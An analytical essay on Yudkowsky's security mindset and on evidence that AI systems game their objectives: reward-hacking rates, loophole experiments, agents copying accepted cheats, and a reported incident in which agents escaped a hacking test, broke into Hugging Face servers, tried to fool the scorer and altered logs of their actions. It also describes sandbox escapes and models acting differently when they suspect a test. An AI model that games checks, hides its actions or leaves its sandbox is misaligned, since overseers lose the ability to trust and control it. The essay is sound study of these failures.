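Yudkowsky had AI in mind from the start. In the first dialogue, which MIRI published, he recalls discussing how to measure an AI system's rate of improvement, in case it made a breakthrough overnight with nobody watching. The other person thought such a rapid gain unlikely. Yudkowsky replied that nobody should have to guess, and that the system should suspend itself after a set amount of improvement until a programmer has checked it.

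For the same reason, he would have operators approve the methods an AI may use (a whitelist) instead of banning the dangerous ones they can think of (a blacklist). A whitelist blocks any new method until someone approves it, so operators don't have to spot each new danger in time to ban it. Gwern doesn't discuss whitelists, but his argument seems to apply to them too, because a list of approved methods is itself an abstraction, and approved methods may combine into something nobody approved. Dullien's attacker, for example, sent only ordinary requests after flipping his bit.

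Another of Yudkowsky's rules, which doesn't depend on the list, is never to run a search that will hurt you if it finds something. Arbital turns this into a test of whether the AI would hurt people if it knew everything and could do anything. If it would, its designers are relying on its weakness, and are already spending computing power on a search that they hope will fail. Yudkowsky accepts strong containment as a precaution, but he thinks the first line of defence should be an AI that doesn't want to do harm.

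A rule against harmful searches doesn't help a designer who has written one without knowing it. By Yudkowsky's account, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber once suggested that an AI with the goal of getting better at compressing its sensory data would do science and create art. Both might help, since a law of nature summarises many observations. But the AI could score far higher by building a device that sends it encrypted strings of zeros and then reveals the key. The strings would look random until the AI had the key, and then they could be compressed to almost nothing. Schmidhuber had apparently checked that the behaviour he liked would score well, but not whether something else would score better. Gwern accuses ordinary users of the same mistake.

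In the second dialogue, *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, Amber has invested in a company that plans to use drones to buy and sell goods. Its head wants to leave security until the prototype works. Coral considers this hopeless, because everything an attacker can reach, directly or indirectly, has to be robust, and nobody can add that robustness afterwards. The extra work would take at least two years or 50% more development time, whichever is less. Coral suggests that the same holds when the optimization pressure comes from inside the system, as it would with a powerful AI.

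The dialogue's title refers to the way odds turn into probabilities. Good advice might multiply a project's odds of success by five. If the odds were a million to one against, they become 200,000 to one against, which is still hopeless, whereas a 15% chance becomes 47%.

One reader, who had worked on fraud prevention for a consultancy, replied that lax security is often reasonable. Companies lose a little to fraud every year, and the elaborate precautions that experts recommend may not be worth the money. Coral concedes this for software that destroys nothing important when it fails. Yudkowsky doesn't put advanced AI in that category.

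### Is training an adversary?

In 2023 Quintin Pope, who researches alignment (getting AI systems to pursue what people want them to), argued that intuitions from computer security don't carry over to machine learning. Swapping two steps of a cryptographic protocol can ruin it, while neural networks tolerate a surprising amount of rearrangement. More importantly, training usually involves no adversary. A filter that stops 99% of new attacks soon stops almost none because attackers adapt to it, but the laws that govern training don't adapt, so a training method that produces an AI with good values 99% of the time stays that good. Users do try to trick finished chatbots, but Pope points out that the chatbots aren't trying to trick themselves.

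Coral's point about optimization answers part of this. In the kilobyte example, the program works on all but one input in 10^2,300, and a search can find the exceptions without anything adapting. So it matters whether the 99% refers to training runs or to situations. If 99 training runs in 100 produce a harmless AI, Pope's figure holds, because nothing steers developers towards the hundredth unless they do some steering themselves by keeping whichever run scores best. If instead a single AI behaves well in 99% of situations and then searches hard for high-scoring ones, it may well end up in the other 1%. Pope grants that a badly trained AI would be an adversary and agrees with Yudkowsky that the aim is never to build one, but he thinks this is much easier than Yudkowsky does.

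A commenter on Arbital had already argued that it's reasonable to assume a system built to maximize X may do so in ways its designers dislike, but much more speculative to assume that a system trained for X will come to pursue some other goal, Y. Yudkowsky replied that the second has already happened once, because evolution selected humans for passing on their genes, and humans want other things. Pope rejects the comparison, arguing that evolution shaped the brain's learning process, whereas training acts directly on what an AI has learned, including its values. His objection is fair, but it leaves open which values training will produce.

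Four years before Pope, the LessWrong writer Ben Pace argued in *Useful Does Not Mean Secure* that AI differs from other engineering because its products may be powerful optimizers. Better insight into such a system can make it more useful without making it safer, just as guards who watch prisoners in office block 17 will get good work out of them there while the prisoners dig a tunnel in block 18. Pace adds that anyone who patches one flaw and then relaxes evidently doesn't believe that a powerful search for the next one is under way.

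Rohin Shah, a safety researcher whose remarks had prompted the post, answered that developers can try to avoid creating powerful adversaries. They would then need very low failure rates, but not security against an opponent. He added that he was assuming gradual progress in AI and would be much less optimistic if it came in sudden jumps.

When developers face opponents, they mostly patch individual weaknesses. *Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?* (2025) describes an arms race over language models, in which attackers find a trick, developers block it, and attackers find another. Tricks include writing a forbidden request in a different language or in base64, a way of encoding data as letters, digits and a few symbols. This patching is ordinary paranoia as Yudkowsky describes it, and Pope's objection doesn't apply here because these users really are adversaries.

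### One skill or two, and who has to prove it

Amber suspects that deep security is only a higher degree of cleverness, and Coral admits that the categories may be fuzzy. Some readers agreed with Amber. One who had taken a computer security class reported that the exam scores formed a single hump, whereas two distinct kinds of student might have produced two. This is weak evidence, because an exam score combines many abilities and such totals tend to form one hump anyway.

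Yudkowsky's evidence isn't much better. He cites websites that require a punctuation mark in every password, but their programmers may have chosen that rule because it was easy to implement. The distinction between the defences is better supported, because hashing removes an assumption and adding a seventh hidden key doesn't. This is true whether or not it takes a different kind of mind to think of hashing.

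Other critics want to see a working attack. They say that people in computer security earn credit by breaking a real product, or at least a toy one, whereas someone who lists everything that might go wrong with AI will look wise when one item comes true, because nobody will remember the rest. Yudkowsky partly agrees. On Arbital, he recommends asking self-described AI safety experts which flaws they have found in other people's proposals, preferably flaws they can demonstrate. But he is asking for flaws in proposals, not failures of running systems, and Coral would fix a crash without waiting for proof that it is exploitable.

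In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to *IABIED Book Review*, they argue that building superintelligent AI in the near future would almost certainly cause human extinction. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) object that the book's argument is unfalsifiable. They have a point about the final step, since nobody could observe an extinction and then revise the theory. The earlier steps are easier to check. If Yudkowsky is right about optimization, AI systems under strong pressure to score well should find loopholes that their designers missed, and researchers can look for those without a superintelligence.

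## Do AI systems exploit specifications in the way the essay predicts?

The essay's one claim about AI is in its passage on the curse of expertise. Gwern writes that optimizers that lack human concepts, such as evolutionary AI, are "so dumb to begin with", but in the long run they can be very good at finding "reward hacks" that surprise people. Without those concepts to benefit from or overvalue, they have to explore the system itself. He says the same of cats and of SMT solvers, programs that search for values satisfying a set of logical conditions.

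Specification gaming means scoring well on an objective as written while failing to do what its designer wanted. People usually call it reward hacking when the objective is a training reward or a test score.

Gwern compares his claim to the bias-variance tradeoff but doesn't explain the comparison. In statistics, bias is the error from a method's built-in assumptions, and variance is the error from chance differences in the data. Suppose two people estimate a quantity whose true value is 12. One assumes it is 10 and never measures, so her squared error is always 4. The other assumes nothing and averages n measurements, each with a variance of 36, so his expected squared error is 36/n. After four measurements his expected squared error is 9, which is still larger than hers. After nine the two are equal, and after 36 his is 1.

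The human map works like the assumption made by the designer of a boat-racing game. She takes it for granted that boats try to finish, so she never considers a boat that circles forever collecting bonus points. A random search produces mostly nonsense at first but eventually produces the circling too. The analogy explains the timing well, but more searching takes the boat further from what the designer wanted, whereas more measurements bring the second person closer to the truth.

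### Collecting the cases

Gwern discusses that problem on another page of his site, *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*. According to the legend, researchers trained a neural network to spot tanks in photographs, then discovered that it had only learned to tell cloudy days from sunny ones. Gwern traced many versions of the story and concluded that it probably never happened. He thinks people should worry more about badly chosen objectives, because better data can't fix them and a better algorithm makes the results worse.

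Gwern adds that before anyone finds a hack, people can't see it because they are "blinded by our knowledge", a problem optimizers don't have. This gives him two explanations that are easy to confuse. Lacking people's assumptions about how a system works would explain why an optimizer finds hacks that they miss. A wrong objective and a strong search would explain why it uses those hacks, whatever it knows.

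Gwern's page includes a long list of real cases. The AI safety researcher Victoria Krakovna combined it with other lists into a larger catalogue, *Specification gaming examples in AI* (2018), and gave Gwern a lot of the credit. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) presents 32 anecdotes, chosen from 90 submissions, from researchers who evolve programs and simulated creatures. In some, the researchers had asked for the wrong thing, and in others evolution exploited a bug. Such collections leave out the runs in which nothing odd happened, so we can't use them to estimate how common the behaviour is.

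Some of Gwern's cases don't involve a lower level of the system. One hobbyist rewarded a robot vacuum cleaner for speed and penalised it for triggering its bumper sensors, and it learned to drive backwards because it had no bumpers on the back. Other cases do involve a lower level. In 1996 Adrian Thompson used evolution to arrange a reconfigurable chip so that it could tell a low tone from a high one. The winning design depended on parts of the chip that weren't connected to the rest, perhaps through electromagnetic effects. Those parts do nothing on a circuit diagram, so the design is a very clear example of working below the abstraction. But it wasn't gaming the specification, because the circuit did the job Thompson wanted.

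### The bicycle that rode in circles

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained a simulated bicycle to balance and ride to a goal. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions and gradually comes to favour those that earn reward. They rewarded the bicycle for riding towards the goal but didn't penalise it for riding away. A passage quoted by Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of lecture slides, gives the result: the bicycle rode in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius around its starting point. (Gwern has it circling the goal, but a perfect circle around the goal would never have brought it any closer.)

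If the reward is one point per metre gained, a bicycle 100 metres from the goal can ride 10 metres toward it, earn 10 points, ride back without losing any, and repeat. Going straight to the goal earns 100 points once, so the looping bicycle is ahead after eleven loops. If it also loses a point for each metre it retreats, each loop earns zero points.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found the general rule. Give every situation s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and pay a bonus for moving from s to s′ of

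F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ is the factor by which a reward shrinks for each step of delay. If γ is 1 and the potential is minus the distance to the goal, the bonus is simply the number of metres gained, or a penalty for metres lost. Over a whole ride the intermediate terms cancel, which leaves Φ(end) − Φ(start), and on a closed loop that is zero. With discounting, the bonus changes the value of every strategy from a given starting point by the same amount, −Φ(s), so the best strategy stays the best. The proof covers only the bonus, though. If the original reward was wrong, it stays wrong.

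In Gwern's formula, W is the ride to the goal, the Xs are "progress" and "arrival", the Ys are the separate rewards for each step, and Z is a running total that adds reward for moving closer to the goal but subtracts nothing for moving away. Blaze's lock had much the same flaw. Its owner thought in whole keys, but the mechanism checked one pin at a time. Similarly, the designers had a whole journey in mind but rewarded each metre separately.

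Gwern's hacker, however, ignores the Xs and understands Z. The bicycle agent had no concept of progress to ignore and found the loop by trial and error, which fits his claim about optimizers. But a courier paid by the same rule would probably find the loop too, despite knowing what a delivery is. So the bicycle example can't show whether the agent's ignorance or the reward caused the behavior.

### Models that know what a test is for

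Language models are a better test because they learn from human writing and can explain what an exam is for and why cheating defeats its purpose. If hacks came mainly from not knowing how people understand a task, these models should hack less than the bicycle-riding system did.

They cheat a great deal. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a review for MIRI, reproduces results from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR measured how often models cheated under different instructions in 2025:

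| Instruction | Attempts with reward hacking |
|---|---|
| Original prompt | 80% |
| Use only methods the designer likely intended | 95% |
| Do not cheat | 80% |
| Do not reward hack | 70% |
| The results will help Alzheimer's research, so take no shortcuts | 70% |

The differences between instructions may be due to chance, since every figure is a multiple of five, which is consistent with as few as twenty attempts per instruction. Still, none of the instructions came close to stopping the cheating.

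Many models write out their reasoning before they act. Some of OpenAI's wrote openly about fudging a test, and one concluded, "Let's hack." According to Rogero, another researcher found an explicit rationale in 72% of reward-hacking episodes. The rationale often presented the exploit as legitimate problem-solving.

Some cheating depends on knowing how models are tested. In March 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes worked out which published benchmark it was taking and then looked for the answers online. It succeeded in two of 18 attempts. A model can hardly do this without knowing what a benchmark is and that people publish answer keys.

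Rogero finds mixed evidence on whether more capable models cheat more often. The software company Cursor found that they generally do, except for GPT models, and the benchmark ImpossibleBench gave the same result, except for Claude models. Results from another benchmark, SpecBench, suggested the opposite. Task difficulty may explain some of the disagreement, because a stronger model can honestly solve problems that a weaker one might cheat on. Models that don't cheat on standard tasks may cheat on harder ones.

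EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* helps separate the ability to find loopholes from the tendency to use them. The research group built about 750 coding problems with 26 kinds of loophole in the programs that check the answers. It trained models on examples of 13 kinds and tested them on the other 13. When asked to look for loopholes, Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B both found about 35% of the new ones. Without that request, GPT-OSS still exploited about 25% and Qwen fewer than 5%.

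Qwen could find loopholes but mostly didn't unless told to look, which looks a little like the blindness Gwern describes in people. The experiment can't rule out that Qwen detected the loopholes without exploiting them. GPT-OSS was equally successful when told to look, but behaved very differently without that instruction.

EleutherAI had first tried to produce hacking through reinforcement learning, but smaller Qwen models learned it very slowly or not at all unless the prompt told them to look for hacks. So pressure to score well doesn't always lead a model to hack, probably because training can only reinforce hacks that the model already tries.

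### When a cheat has been accepted

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 AI agents. Each agent got a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code would fail. The agent could submit correct code anyway, report the test, or cheat by writing code just to pass it, which the instructions forbade. Only 7% of agents working alone cheated. Among agents who saw a teammate's cheat marked "accepted" in a shared record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

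Even without an example to copy, 30 of 68 single agents cheated when Vaid included one sentence telling them that code passing the visible tests is accepted. With an empty record and no such sentence, 4 of 68 cheated. When the record also showed that an audit had reversed the acceptance of a cheat, copying fell from 96% to 68%.

Gwern's hacker is supposed to ignore words like "accepted." These agents acted more like his security guard, who lets in anyone with the right badge. They often cited the acceptance as their reason for copying, but Vaid puts more trust in the experiments that changed the label, because written reasoning can leave out the real causes.

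The record also influenced agents by showing them how to cheat. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who saw them cheated. In networks of 256 agents, where nothing was marked as accepted, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Every agent had the rule in its instructions, so ignorance of the rule can't explain the cheating.

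Permission seems to matter during training as well, though an optimizer with no human concepts would have no use for it. Rogero describes an Anthropic finding that models which learned to reward hack also became more prone to deception and sabotage. Telling a model during training that hacking was allowed reduced this spillover, for reasons researchers don't understand well.

One model, Claude Opus 5.5, never copied an accepted cheat that it could see, and instead reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. Vaid suggests that differences in training may partly explain this, but notes that in another study an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did. The models' ranking may depend on the setting, and all of Vaid's tasks were programming problems with the same kind of flaw.

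### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was running AI agents with reduced safeguards through ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. The agents left the test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI didn't find out for about a week.

Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that investigators from METR and Redwood Research, two research organisations, concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked. The agents had already found a way to produce answers without solving the problems as intended, and were trying to trick the scorer into treating those answers as genuine. They also altered records of their own actions. Early accounts had instead said that the agents were after the answers to the test.

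Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident*, written before the investigators reported, calls the incident a "textbook-perfect example" of an AI pursuing success at its task in ways its creators didn't intend, though it also sets out the case for seeing the incident as a badly run test: a hacking exam naturally suggests hacking, OpenAI had turned off some of the usual guardrails, and some experts thought the company might have botched the test environment.

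Both readings can be right. A poorly built environment would explain how the agents got out, and the reduced safeguards help explain why they were willing to hack. Neither explains why the agents worked so hard to hide what they had done. That effort makes sense only if they expected the scorer to reject their answers, and the written reasoning that METR reviewed supports this.

Systems without human concepts can also fool a judge. In one of Gwern's cases, a simulated robot arm learned to hover between the camera and its target so that it appeared to have reached the target. But the arm found that position by chance in training, whereas the agents wrote down what they were trying to get from the scorer and why.

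OpenAI found that the agents behaved worst when they had plenty of time and a task that might be impossible. Of the tasks the agents discussed on an improvised message board, 93% were among the hardest 22%. People also ask for more help with hard problems, so the figure doesn't prove much by itself. But it fits one of Vaid's results, in which seeing six honest teammates fail raised cheating from 0% to 14%.

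### Leaving the sandbox

Gaming an objective and breaking a security boundary are different, though the Hugging Face agents did both. The bicycle gamed its reward without entering any state its designers had ruled out, so it needed no exploit, which Dullien defines as a program for a weird machine. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models did the reverse, crossing a security boundary without gaming their objective. The models entered real companies' systems during hacking tests. They had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. A model in that position can break into a real system just by doing its assigned task.

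*Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that, according to Anthropic, its new model Claude Mythos 5.2 is better at finding vulnerabilities but less likely to leave its sandbox, an isolated test environment, in controlled tests. This is some evidence against the idea that models that are better at hacking must be worse at staying inside their sandboxes. However, a model that gets better at respecting boundaries won't necessarily game specifications less.

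The newer model also suspected more often that it was being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a LessWrong post, cites a separate set of audits in which researchers examined the model's internal states. Awareness of a test seemed to shape a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how this awareness changes behaviour. If the model stays in the sandbox partly because it suspects a test, the controlled tests overstate how well it behaves in real use.

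### Ignorance or pressure

Anthropic's earlier models had a greater tendency than Mythos 5.2 to leave the sandbox. Their knowledge of what a sandbox is for was presumably about as good, so something in the training is a better explanation than ignorance.

OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, ran a more direct test. As Rogero describes it, they taught OpenAI's o3 model what users and developers wanted and what the grading program rewarded, then watched what it did when the two conflicted. The model strongly favoured what the grader rewarded, and did so more as training went on.

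Pressure to score well therefore explains gaming by language models better than ignorance of human abstractions does. Gwern's claim about ignorance holds up better for evolution and simple reinforcement learning, where a search without human preconceptions can find a use for disconnected parts of a chip that no engineer would have tried. But a system that knows those abstractions can still exploit a bad objective, and its knowledge makes some new hacks possible, such as recognising when it is being tested. Gwern's warning on his tank page that a better algorithm makes a wrong objective more dangerous fits language models better than the claim in his essay.

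The evidence is also relevant to Pope's objection that training involves no adversary. Opus 5.5's 84 reports suggest that developers can train a capable model not to exploit an obvious loophole, as Pope would expect. The o3 result suggests that training can also teach a model to put the grader ahead of the people it works for, even if nobody intends that.
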